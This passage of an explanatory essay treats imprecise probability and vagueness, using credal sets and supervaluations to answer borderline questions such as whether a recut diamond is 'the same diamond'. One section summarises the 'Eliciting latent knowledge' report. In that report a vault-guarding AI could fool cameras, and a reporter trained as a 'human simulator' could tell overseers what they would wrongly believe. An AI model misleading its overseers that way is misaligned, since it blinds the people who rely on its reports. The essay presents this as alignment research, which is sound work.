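# Sets of Probabilities as Answers to Questions Without a Determinate Answer

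## Credence, vagueness and sets of probability functions

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory in which a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, represents a state of opinion. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have mostly used such sets where evidence is thin or conflicting. Another proposal is to use them for indeterminate questions, which are questions that all the facts, together with the meanings of the words, leave without a definite yes or no. For example, someone may know to the millimetre that a man's height is 180 centimetres, and know as well as anyone how English speakers use the word "tall", and still find nothing that makes it correct to answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether he is tall. A person who has to give a probability that the man is tall might offer 0.5 because it lies in the middle. The proposal replaces that number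 with a set containing one probability function for each admissible way of making "tall" precise.

### Credence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 to 1. Credence 1 in rain tomorrow is certainty that it will rain, and credence 0 is certainty that it will not. On the orthodox theory, Bayesianism, a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. These rules give 1 to a claim that must be true and 0 to a claim that cannot be true. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences, so a person with credence 0.7 in rain must have credence 0.3 in no rain. A probability function is any assignment of numbers to claims that obeys these rules, and *p*(*X*) is the number that *p* assigns to the claim *X*.

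Bayesianism also has a rule for learning, which goes by the name of conditioning. When a person learns that *E* is true, and learns nothing else, the new credence in *X* should be

*p*(*X* | *E*) = *p*(*X* and *E*) / *p*(*E*).

In effect, the person rules out every possibility that conflicts with *E* and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose someone throws a fair die out of the person's sight. The person's credence that it shows a six is 1/6. A reliable witness then reports that the number is even, which had a probability of 1/2, so the credence in a six rises to 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

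Philosophers disagree about what the number measures. One interpretation ties it to betting, so that a person with credence 0.7 in rain is indifferent between buying and selling, for 70 pence, a ticket that pays a pound if it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces this interpretation to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

### Vagueness and precisifications

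A word is vague if it has borderline cases, but not every case that looks borderline is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if that is near the threshold, consult a chart of weights and heights. He is a borderline case only relative to a method if a better method may settle the matter. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would settle it, because the concept of obesity leaves an "incompleteness in the question itself". People can mistake the first kind of case for the second. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question without an answer. People who declare a question indeterminate too early give up on an answer that inquiry could have found.

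Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, attributes absolute borderline cases to a deficiency of meaning. For example, he stipulates that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, which leaves 14 undecided. This deficiency differs from ambiguity, where a word has too many meanings, and from generality, since a general term such as "greater than 15" covers many cases but leaves none in doubt. According to Fine, the distinguishing feature of a vague gap is that speakers could close it by a decision that extends the word's meaning without changing it.

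A precisification is one admissible way of making such a decision, so that every case gets a yes or a no. For "tall", said of adult men, each precisification is a cut-off within some admissible range, say from 175 to 185 centimetres. A cut-off of 150 is not admissible, because it would count clearly short men as tall. Supervaluationism, the view Fine defends, counts a vague sentence as determinately true if it is true on every precisification, determinately false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate if it is true on only some. "He is tall", said of the man of 180 centimetres, is indeterminate because it is true with the cut-off at 178 and false with the cut-off at 182. "He is tall or he is not tall" is true wherever the cut-off falls. So is "If he is tall, then his brother, who is three centimetres taller, is tall too", although neither half is determinately true.

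Fine calls these links between indeterminate sentences penumbral connections, and they are his main argument against the simpler proposal to add a third truth value, "indefinite", to true and false. His example is a blob of colour on the border of pink and red. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, since nothing can be both. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, since it amounts to "The blob is pink". Both conjunctions join two indefinite sentences, so no rule that works out a conjunction's value from the values of its parts can give both results. Supervaluationism can, because no way of sharpening the colour words makes the blob both pink and red, while some ways, but not all, make it pink.

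Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts supervaluationism among the most popular theories, together with the degree theory of truth, on which "He is tall" can be partly true, and the epistemic theory. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that "tall" has a sharp threshold and that nobody can know where it lies. If they are right, there is a fact about whether the man of 180 centimetres is tall, and doubt about it is ordinary ignorance. So the proposal to answer with one probability function per precisification needs a theory closer to Fine's.

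It also inherits a difficulty from him. If the admissible cut-offs begin at 175 centimetres, why not at 174? The word "admissible" seems to have borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness, and any definite list of precisifications draws a line that ordinary usage does not.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability functions that represents one state of opinion. One can picture it as a committee in which each member has exact credences about everything and the members disagree. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest number that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (Strictly they are the infimum and the supremum, since the numbers in an infinite set may approach a bound without reaching it.)

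An example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 shows how this works. Someone will draw one marble from an urn of ninety. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The number of blue marbles could be anything from 0 to 60, and a natural credal set has one probability function for each possibility. All 61 functions give red a probability of 1/3. Blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, and so does yellow. The upper probability of a claim always equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation, so "not blue" has a lower probability of 1/3.

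The standard rule for updating a credal set on evidence is to condition each member separately and drop any member that gave the evidence a probability of 0. Suppose we learn that the marble drawn is not yellow. Some members then change as follows.

| Blue marbles, according to the member | Credence in blue before | Credence in blue after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 45 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
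| 60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Every member between the extremes has become more confident of blue, but the lower and upper probabilities of blue have not changed. Someone who kept only the range could not tell that any member had changed. The probability of red, meanwhile, has gone from exactly 1/3 to a range from 1/3 to 1. Evidence can widen a credal set as well as narrow it. In some cases it widens the set whatever one learns, and a well-known objection is based on these cases.

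Ranges also leave out the connections between claims. Blue and yellow each have a range from 0 to 2/3. The ranges alone would allow both to be very unlikely, but the two probabilities add up to 2/3 in every member of the set, so at least one must be 1/3 or more. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the range of values for a claim as the whole of the belief in it. This is similar to Fine's point about the blob, because in both cases the connection between two claims appears only when they are evaluated together, in each member or under each precisification.

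Higher-order vagueness is a problem here too. If 0.5 is too exact to express an opinion, a set with sharp boundaries may also be too exact, and one could ask for a set of sets. The encyclopedia gives a pragmatic answer. Someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the moon, while someone predicting the tides has to include it, but neither has to include Venus. That seems a fair reply for a model of belief, which needs to be only as precise as its use requires. It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants the members of the set to match the precisifications that really are admissible.

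### Where the sets came from

Doubts about single numbers are old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* to the same entry begins with John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. The statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the theory of credal sets in detail from the 1970s on. He required a credal set to be convex, meaning that it also contains every weighted average of its members, because he thought each average was a possible way to resolve the conflict between them. The term "imprecise probability" became common largely through Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which built a theory of statistics on the idea. Among philosophers, Bas van Fraassen called the set a person's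 "representor", and James Joyce gave the picture of the committee, which he credits to Adam Elga.

Joyce also gave one of the most persuasive reasons for using sets, which is that they can distinguish the balance of evidence from its weight. For example, we might know that one coin is fair, having seen about half of a hundred tosses come up heads, and know nothing about the bias of another. The evidence is balanced between heads and tails for the next toss of either coin, so a Bayesian with a single probability function will usually give heads 0.5 in both cases. But the first number is based on a great deal of evidence and the second on none. Credal sets can represent this difference by giving heads the single value 0.5 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin.

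Defenders of single functions reply that their theory also represents the weight of evidence, through how credences respond to new evidence. One more head hardly changes the credence about the fair coin but changes the credence about the unknown coin a good deal. This is true and captures part of what weight means, but it does not explain why a person might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin now, before seeing more tosses, since both bets have the same expected value when both credences are 0.5. The width of a range is also not a reliable measure of how much evidence there is. Two equally trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias give us more evidence than we had before, yet the range may well stay wide.

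### Unknown credences, unsettled credences and unsettled questions

Writers on this subject use "imprecise" and "indeterminate" for several different things, and a set of probability functions can stand for any of them.

A person may have an exact credence without being able to say what it is. On a view that commentators often attribute to Good, the mind has a black box containing a precise probability function, but introspection yields only rough comparisons, such as that rain is more likely than snow. A set of functions then reflects the limits of introspection as a way of measuring credence, and one member of the set is the person's actual probability function. Levi reserved the word "imprecise" for this situation.

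By "indeterminate" he meant something else, a credence that is itself unsettled, even if the person knows their own mind well. He wrote that declining to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify one. In that case, no single member of the set is the right one.

Many people offered bets on Ellsberg's urn would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If someone maximises expected value with a single probability function, the first preference requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no function fits both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele has pointed out that a hidden exact credence therefore cannot rationalise these choices. Unsettled credences might rationalise them, although how to choose with a credal set is contested.

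In both of Levi's situations the question has an answer. The marble has a definite colour, and the coin will land heads or tails. But even if we know everything about the man of 180 centimetres, we still have to give "He is tall" a probability of 1 on some precisifications and 0 on others. The probability functions in this set agree about his height and everything else we could measure, and differ only in the meaning they assign to "tall".

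Such a set can also arise when we are uncertain about the facts but have good evidence. Suppose the man is behind a screen, and good statistics justify a credence of exactly 0.8 that he is over 178 centimetres tall and exactly 0.3 that he is over 182. Then "He is tall" gets 0.8 on the precisification that sets the threshold at 178 centimetres and 0.3 on the one that sets it at 182. A person with scanty evidence about a definite question could report the same two numbers, and more evidence might bring that person's numbers together. Measuring the man could also bring the numbers together, but if he is between 178 and 182 centimetres tall, it would move them to 1 and 0.

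One could try to recover a single number by giving each cut-off a weight and averaging. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* includes a curve calculated in this way. It gives the probability that a man's height exceeds the threshold for "tall", assuming that the threshold is normally distributed with a mean of 180 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. For a man of exactly 180 centimetres, the probability is 0.5. The curve may be a good description of how speakers vary. But using it as a credence treats the threshold as a hidden fact with a known probability distribution, and someone who thinks the question indeterminate denies that there is such a fact.

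### A reporter for an AI system

AI safety researchers have met indeterminate questions while trying to get AI systems to reveal what they know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI protects a diamond from thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to people. But a plan could look excellent because it replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or interferes with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must in some sense have registered the swap or the interference. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to add a reporter, which developers would train to answer human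 questions about what the system knows, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations that people can judge for themselves, but two quite different reporters would do equally well on them. A "direct translator" expresses the predictor's picture of events in human concepts and answers from that. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, which is when the reporter is needed.

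Direct translation is hard because the predictor's model of the world need not contain the things we ask about. It may record what occupies each position in space but have no entry for diamonds. In an easy case, the translator could search the positions for the diamond and report where it is. Christiano and colleagues worry about much messier mismatches, in which the system reasons in terms that people would not recognise as concepts. Vagueness adds a problem that better translation does not remove. Suppose someone has slowly replaced the diamond's carbon atoms. Even if the predictor tracked every atom correctly, there might be no fact about whether this is the same diamond for the reporter to report.

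The report deliberately leaves such cases out. To show that a training method fails, a critic has to find an answer that is unambiguously wrong, which usually requires a central example of something, not a borderline case. A footnote gives the example of a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it. This is a central example of undetectable robbery, while exchanging the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not. The report calls the restricted problem "narrow" elicitation, where "we're not dealing with cases that involve definitional ambiguity or explaining novel concepts".

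They have two reasons. First, all the approaches they consider already fail in plain cases, so there is no need to argue about unclear ones. Second, narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. And if the world is going well, whether people are safe should not depend on a borderline case, since something has already gone wrong once it is ambiguous whether human beings are alive and healthy.

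They also suggest handling some borderline cases by asking about causes. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it may be ambiguous whether the object on the plate counts as a strawberry, and the reporter need not answer that question. It should still be able to report that nobody picked the object from a strawberry plant. Or suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. It may be unclear whether it is the same chair afterwards, but it would be plainly false to answer that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

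This is good advice for an overseer (a person or body that relies on the system's answers to judge or control it) who already knows that the original question is bad, but it is not obvious how the overseer would learn this from the reporter. One training scheme in the report penalises an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. In a true borderline case, neither "yes" nor "no" is unambiguously worse, so the scheme penalises neither and would not stop a reporter from learning to give one of them with complete confidence.

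A reporter that answered 0.5 would avoid the false confidence, but it would give the same number for a diamond that a thief had an even chance of stealing last night. A guard could find out whether the diamond was stolen by going to look, but looking would reveal nothing more if the atoms have changed and the overseer already knows it.

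## A recut diamond: one probability for each precisification

Suppose a jeweller gets into the vault at night, cuts the round diamond on the pedestal into a square one and leaves it there. In the morning someone asks whether the diamond that the owner locked up is still in the vault. The stone on the pedestal consists of carbon from the original, so in one sense the diamond is still there. But a buyer who had already paid for the round diamond could fairly complain that it no longer exists. Two people could know exactly what the jeweller did and still give different answers, and English usage does not determine which answer is correct.

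Two precisifications can represent the disagreement. On the material precisification, the diamond is still in the vault if the stone there consists of the original's carbon, whatever its shape. On the form precisification, it is still there only if the original cut has survived continuously on the pedestal, which rules out a copy left by a thief. A recut stone therefore counts only on the material precisification. Both precisifications are simplifications. For instance, cutting grinds away part of a stone, so a full version of the material precisification would need a rule about how much carbon has to remain.

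### The formula

The AI system that runs the vault may also be unsure what happened overnight. Say that it gives a probability of 0.6 to the stone being untouched, 0.3 to its being recut and 0.1 to its being stolen. These are probabilities of physical states, and each precisification gives a definite yes or no in every state. For a precisification *k*, the probability of "yes" is

*p*ₖ(yes) = the sum of *p*(*s*) over all physical states *s* in which *k* makes the answer yes.

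On the form precisification, only the untouched stone counts, so the probability is 0.6. On the material precisification, the recut stone counts too, so the probability is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The answer to the question is the set {0.6, 0.9}.

The function *p* on the right of the formula has no subscript because both precisifications share it. A claim in purely physical terms, such as that a grinding wheel touched the stone, therefore has the same probability on both. Only claims that contain words like "the same diamond" can differ in probability. Each *p*ₖ obeys the ordinary rules of probability because *k* sorts every state into either yes or no, so the two functions form a credal set.

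The work on eliciting latent knowledge already contains the formula for a single precisification. Christiano and colleagues make their diamond story exact by moving it to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid and conditions on its observations. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, each corresponding to an exact pattern of cells. When they ask how probable it is that an object is at a given place and time, the honest translator looks up the object's pattern and adds up the probabilities of the histories in which that pattern appears at that place and time.

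The look-up returns one pattern per object. For a vague word, it would have to return several patterns, and the translator would repeat the addition for each. The extension to several precisifications, the figures for the diamond, and the results about width below are original to this reference.

"The same diamond" would still be vague if a translator had only one pattern. The translator would answer 0.6 or 0.9, depending on which pattern its developers or training supplied, and the person asking would not know there had been a choice. Requiring the translator to be honest does not settle which number it should give. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors, who formalize the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, count a system as honest if it accurately reports its beliefs about the world. A system with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 could give either answer without misreporting any belief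 about the stone.

Ignorance can produce the same two numbers. Suppose nobody could have recut the stone, and two security consultants disagree about how often thieves defeat the alarm. One gives a probability of 0.6 that the diamond is still there, and the other gives 0.9. The consultants have different probability functions over physical states but use "the diamond" with the same single meaning. Both kinds of disagreement can occur together. For example, one consultant might give the system's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for untouched, recut and stolen, while the other gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

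| | Form | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Consultant B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Without its labels this is the set {0.5, 0.6, 0.9}, in which 0.6 stands for two different opinions. Consultant A reaches 0.6 by being fairly confident that nobody touched the stone and not counting a recut one, while Consultant B is less confident but does count a recut one. A labelled set avoids the confusion by giving each probability with its precisification and, where opinions about the facts also differ, with the person or model it came from.

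### Three situations with the same midpoint

In each of the following situations, the system again has a single probability function over physical states, and the midpoint between the form and material probabilities is 0.5.

| Untouched | Recut | Stolen | Form | Material | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | {0.5} |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | {0, 1} |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | {0.25, 0.75} |

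The set {0.5} represents ordinary ignorance about a theft, and it will become {1} or {0} once a guard has looked. When the stone is certainly recut, the set will still be {0, 1} after a visit. In the mixed situation, there is an even chance that the guard will find a recut stone. Otherwise the stone will be untouched or gone, and the visit will settle the question.

Someone who received only the midpoint could not tell whether to send the guard. This is an objection to reporting 0.5, and it holds even if 0.5 is a reasonable degree of confidence in a borderline claim.

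### When the width measures indeterminacy

The widths of these three sets are 0, 1 and 0.5. Each width equals the probability that the stone is recut, and a recut stone is the only borderline case in these examples. This might suggest that the width of the range gives the probability of a borderline case in general.

This works here because whatever qualifies under the form precisification also qualifies under the material one, but not the reverse. An untouched stone contributes to both probabilities and cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves only the recut stone. The same holds for "tall", however many cut-offs are admissible, because a man who meets one cut-off also meets every lower one. If the cut-offs run from 175 to 185 centimetres, the width of the range for "He is tall" is the probability that his height falls between those two values.

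The width of the set can differ from the probability of a borderline case. If a machine replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time while preserving the cut, the resulting stone counts as the same diamond on the form precisification but not on the material one. Suppose the system assigns probability 0.4 to the stone being untouched, 0.3 to its being recut and 0.3 to its atoms having been replaced. On the form precisification, the diamond is still in the vault if the stone is untouched or has new atoms, so the probability is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. On the material precisification, it is still there if the stone is untouched or recut, so the probability is also 0.7. The set is therefore {0.7}, which has width 0, although the probability of a borderline case is 0.6.

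For two precisifications, let *a* be the probability of the states that count only by material and *b* the probability of those that count only by form. The width is the difference between *a* and *b*, and the probability of a borderline case is *a* + *b*. The width and this probability are equal only if *a* or *b* is 0.

With more precisifications there is still a one-sided guarantee. Every precisification counts all the states that are a yes on every precisification, so the lower probability cannot fall below the probability of those states. By the same reasoning, the upper probability cannot exceed the probability of the states that are a yes on at least one. The width can therefore understate the probability of a borderline case but never overstate it. If there are finitely many precisifications, the two are equal exactly when one precisification is the strictest, counting only what all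 of them count, and another is the most lenient, counting whatever any of them counts. (States with probability 0 make no difference.)

So when a system has a single probability function over physical states, a wide range proves that a borderline case is likely, but a narrow range leaves open whether one is. The worst case is a stone that has certainly been either recut or filled with new atoms, with probability 0.5 for each. The diamond is a borderline case either way, yet both precisifications give 0.5, so the answer is {0.5}, the same as for an even chance of theft. Labelling each probability with its precisification does not help, because "form 0.5, material 0.5" describes both situations.

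### The probability of a clear yes

A more direct approach is to give the probability of a clear yes and the probability of a clear no. The computer scientist Jonathan Lawry does something close to this in *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines* (2015). He starts from three truth values, "true", "borderline" and "false", and assigns probabilities to the different ways sentences might receive them. He then gives each sentence a belief pair. The lower number is the probability that the sentence is true and the upper is the probability that it is not false, so the gap between them is the probability that it is borderline.

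One of his examples uses two throws of a fair die. "The sum is about 5" is true if the sum is 5, borderline if it is 4 or 6, and false otherwise. Four of the 36 outcomes add up to 5 and twelve add up to 4, 5 or 6, so the belief pair is 1/9 and 1/3. The probability of a borderline case is the difference, 2/9.

For the diamond, the lower number is the probability that the answer is "determinately yes", meaning yes on every precisification. The upper number is the probability that it is "not determinately no", meaning yes on at least one precisification.

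| What the system believes | Form | Material | Determinately yes | Not determinately no | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched 0.6, recut 0.3, stolen 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Untouched 0.4, recut 0.3, atoms replaced 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Untouched 0.5, stolen 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Recut 0.5, atoms replaced 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recut 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

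The belief pair distinguishes the even chance of theft from the even chance of two kinds of tampering, which the labelled set could not do. Unlike the labelled set, though, it does not distinguish the last two rows. An owner who cares only about the carbon would want to know the difference, because all the carbon is in the vault if the stone is certainly recut, whereas in the row above there is an even chance that it is gone.

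A system could avoid both confusions by reporting the probability of each pattern of answers: yes on both precisifications, yes by material only, yes by form only, and no on both. For two precisifications, the labelled set and the probability of "determinately yes" are enough to work out all four probabilities. Ten precisifications could produce up to 1,024 patterns, although most would usually have probability 0.

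Lawry's lower numbers do not follow the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. In the mixed situation, with untouched at 0.25, recut at 0.5 and stolen at 0.25, "The diamond is in the vault" is determinately true with probability 0.25, and so is its negation. But "It is in the vault or it is not" gets 1 because it is true on every precisification. Belief pairs built from precisifications are mathematically the same as the belief and plausibility functions of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability theory in which the support for a claim and the support for its negation may add up to less than 1. Within each precisification, the ordinary rule still holds. The claim and its negation have probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 by form, and 0.75 and 0.25 by material.

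Lawry also defines the midpoint of the pair, which is the expected truth value of the sentence if "borderline" counts as one half. For a question with two precisifications, it always equals the midpoint of the labelled set, so it is 0.5 in each of the last three rows of the table.

Adding precisifications to the list can also restore the link between width and borderline cases. On a strict reading, which an insurer might insist on, the stone must have the same carbon in the same cut, so neither a recut stone nor one with new atoms counts. On a lenient reading, either the same carbon or the same cut is enough. If both readings are admissible, the example with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has four precisifications, with probabilities 0.4 (strict), 0.7 (form), 0.7 (material) and 1 (lenient). The width is now 0.6, which is the probability of a borderline case.

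Lawry calls sets of precisifications of this kind complete bounded supervaluations. In these, any combination of verdicts on the basic borderline sentences is admissible, which here would be "A recut stone is the same diamond" and "A stone with new atoms is the same diamond". He proves that a minimal and a maximal precisification are enough to fix the truth value of any sentence that doesn't use both a basic claim and its negation.

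It is doubtful that English allows both the strict and the lenient reading of "the same diamond". The strict reading seems natural enough. On the lenient reading, sameness would depend on the carbon when a jeweller changes the cut and on the cut when a machine changes the carbon, and it is hard to say what single thing someone who used the phrase that way would be keeping track of. If only the strict reading is added to the list, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.7, and its width is half the probability of a borderline case.

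This also shows that a set of probabilities is only as good as the list of precisifications behind it. Lawry treats part of the problem of getting that list right as ordinary uncertainty. A language learner who picks up words from scattered conversations may be unsure where the borderline region begins and ends, so Lawry puts probabilities on the position of its edges as well as on the facts. With the diamond, a system might be 80 per cent sure that speakers leave the question undecided for recut stones and 20 per cent sure that they answer yes. For a stone that is certainly recut, "determinately yes" would then have a probability of 0.2. This deals with doubt about how people use a word, but it does not help if their use itself leaves the edge of the borderline region unclear, because then there is no correct position to be uncertain about.

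### The convex hull and total ignorance

Levi's requirement that a credal set be convex is a problem for the recut diamond because it adds probabilities that neither precisification gives. The convex hull of a set contains every weighted average of its members. If we are certain that the stone is recut, the form precisification gives 0 and the material precisification gives 1. An average that gives the material precisification weight *w* is *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0 = *w*. Since *w* can be any number from 0 to 1, the hull of {0, 1} is the whole interval [0, 1].

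Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, lists several prominent defenders of credal sets, including Joyce and Walley, who already use that interval for a different case. They hold that someone with no evidence about a claim should have a credence spread over [0, 1]. A system that knew everything about the stone would therefore give the same answer as a system that knew nothing about it.

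These states of opinion are very different, as Lawry illustrates with a woman called Ethel. We learn something about her height if we are told that she is borderline short, but not if we are told only that it is unknown whether she is short. Similarly, a guard who hears that the diamond in the first example has become a borderline case can infer that someone has recut it, because neither an untouched diamond nor a stolen one would be borderline.

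Rinard thinks [0, 1] is wrong even for ignorance. She imagines an urn called GREEN, which contains only green marbles, and an urn called MYSTERY, whose contents are unknown. We should be more confident of drawing a green marble from GREEN than from MYSTERY. If every member of the credal set has to respect that comparison, no member can give probability 1 to drawing green from MYSTERY, because the probability of drawing green from GREEN would then have to be greater than 1. So the set of values for drawing green from MYSTERY cannot be [0, 1].

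Her argument is convincing, but it does little to remove the confusion about the diamond. She offers the range from 0.00001 to 0.99999 as an accurate, if unspecific, description of a suitable attitude to MYSTERY. If a vault's AI system reported that range, few people would realise that it meant something quite different from [0, 1].

Her other argument concerns learning. Suppose either all or exactly one-tenth of the marbles in an urn are green, and we begin with [0, 1] for "All are green". After we draw one green marble, a member that began with probability *x* moves to *x* / (0.1 + 0.9*x*). The member that began at 1/11 moves to 1/2, and the one that began at 1/2 moves to 10/11. But 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the members in between still fill the whole interval. Rinard points out that the range would still be [0, 1] after four billion draws of green marbles with replacement.

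This immobility is a serious defect in a representation of ignorance, because four billion green marbles are excellent evidence about the urn. But it is right for the recut diamond. Once the system knows that the stone is recut, it already knows the stone's relevant properties, so further measurements should not change {0, 1}. This difference is a good reason not to use one set for both ignorance and cases like the diamond.

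The extra members of the hull are also hard to interpret. On the standard reading, which Rinard adopts, each function in the set is a way of making the believer's state of mind precise, and whatever all the functions agree on is determinately true of the believer. In the diamond case, each function is instead a way of making the question precise. The system's state of mind is already precise, because it has exact probabilities for untouched, recut and stolen. If the system is certain that the stone was recut, no admissible meaning of "the diamond" makes the probability 0.5. That number makes sense only on the epistemic theory of vagueness, which holds that "the diamond" has a hidden correct meaning.

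Averaging can also make independent events appear dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two abstract claims, and its numbers also fit two diamonds in separate vaults. Suppose each diamond is untouched, recut or stolen with probability 1/3 each, independently of the other diamond. If we identify the diamonds by form, each is still in its vault with probability 1/3, and both are with probability 1/9. If we identify them by material, the probabilities are 2/3 and 4/9. Either way, the probability for the pair is the product of the separate probabilities, as it should be for independent events.

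The even average of these two functions gives 1/2 for each diamond and 5/18 for both, which is more than 1/2 × 1/2. Someone who used the average would raise the probability for the second diamond from 1/2 to 5/9 on learning that the first was "still in its vault". This happens because, under the average, the news about the first diamond counts as evidence that "still in its vault" has the material meaning. No physical link between the vaults justifies the increase.

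Leaving out the averages is not quite enough, because the bare set {0, 1} could also come from two witnesses, one certain that a thief had taken the diamond and the other certain that nobody had touched it. Labelling each probability with its precisification, as in "form 0, material 1", prevents the answer from being mistaken for their disagreement or for ignorance.

### Making related claims precise together

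A label has to cover more than one sentence. Suppose the system knows that the stone has been recut, and the owner asks whether the diamond is still in the vault and whether someone has destroyed it. If the diamond is identified by its material, it is still in the vault and nobody has destroyed it. If it is identified by its form, the jeweller destroyed it, so it is not in the vault. Each question on its own therefore gets the set {0, 1}.

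If the system used the form precisification for the question about the vault and the material precisification for the question about destruction, it would tell the owner that the diamond is not in the vault and that nobody has destroyed it. The owner would reasonably conclude that it is intact somewhere else and start searching for it. Each answer is correct on some admissible precisification, but no single precisification makes both correct.

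This is the practical side of what Fine calls penumbral connection. The boundaries of related words move together, so deciding where one applies also decides where the other does. Fine supposes that his blob on the border of pink and red is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, but "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, because we may sharpen "pink" and "small" independently. For the recut diamond, "It is in the vault and someone has destroyed it" is like "pink and red" and gets {0}. If the stone is also a borderline case of "large", "It is in the vault and it is large" is like "pink and small" and gets {0, 1}.

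Some of these connections hold among the borderline cases of a single word, as with the man of 180 centimetres and his taller brother. If a diamond that lost half its carbon still counts as the same diamond, so must one that lost a quarter. Other connections hold between different words. Fine suggests that if sociology is to be a science, then so is psychology, and he describes the connections as a web across the whole language. A precisification therefore sharpens the whole language, so "material" in a labelled set should stand for the same decision in every answer the system gives.

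According to Fine, this is also a reason not to treat vagueness as simple ambiguity. An ambiguous sentence is like several pictures printed on top of one another, which we can separate and inspect one by one. A vague sentence is more like an unfinished picture "with marginal notes for completion", which limit how we may finish it. The two precisifications of "the same diamond" are a little closer to the superimposed pictures than the cut-offs for "tall" are, because each is easy to name and has its own rationale. The many ways of sharpening "healthy" or "safe" may not be as easy to name.

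Lawry is less sure that the connections are binding. He thinks it is "rather a subjective judgement" whether "It is in the vault and it is not in the vault" must be false of a recut diamond, and he cites an experiment in which David Ripley found evidence that people will accept contradictions about borderline cases. The alternative is a logic developed by Stephen Kleene, in which the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts and a conjunction of two borderline sentences is always borderline. In the mixed situation, where the probability that the stone was recut is 0.5, Kleene's rules give the contradiction about the vault a 0.5 probability of being borderline, whereas on every precisification its probability of being true is 0.

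The choice between these views matters less for simple questions than one might expect. Lawry proves that Kleene's rules agree with complete bounded supervaluations on every sentence in which "not" applies only to basic claims and no basic claim appears together with its negation. But complete bounded supervaluations use sets of precisifications that allow every combination of verdicts, even that the diamond is in the vault and someone has destroyed it. When two borderline claims exclude each other, their conjunction is still borderline under Kleene's rules, so an owner who relied on them could not rule out this combination, though everyone agrees it did not happen. People may say that a recut diamond both is and isn't the same diamond, but they may mean only that it is the same in one respect and different in another, which a labelled set can express.

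Fine later moved away from supervaluationism. In *The Possibility of Vagueness*, he proposes that vagueness lies in a whole range of cases and not in any single one. The formula for the diamond depends on his earlier view, because it needs precisifications that give a yes or no in every physical state.

Even on the earlier view, labelling whole languages could require many labels, since ten independent vague words with two sharpenings each have 1,024 joint precisifications. Most of the differences between them are irrelevant to any one question. For example, how we sharpen "bald" has no effect on where the diamond is. A system can group the precisifications that agree about the question and report one probability for each group. If the owner then asks whether anyone has destroyed a large diamond, the system has to split the groups and keep the old labels attached to the new answers.

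## A patch between red and orange: what confidence a borderline claim deserves

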